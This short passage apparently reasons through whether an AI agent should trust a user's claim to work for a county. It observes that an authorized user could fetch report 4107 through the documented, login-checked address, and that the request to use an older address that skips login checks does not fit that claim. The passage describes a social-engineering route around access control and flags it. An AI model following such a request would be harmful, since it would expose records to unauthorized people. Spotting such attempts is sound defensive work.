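The claim to work for the county matters more but is easier to test. If the user is allowed to read drafts, the agent can log in with the user's account and request report 4107 at the documented address. A job with the county would not explain why the agent needs an older address that doesn't check logins.
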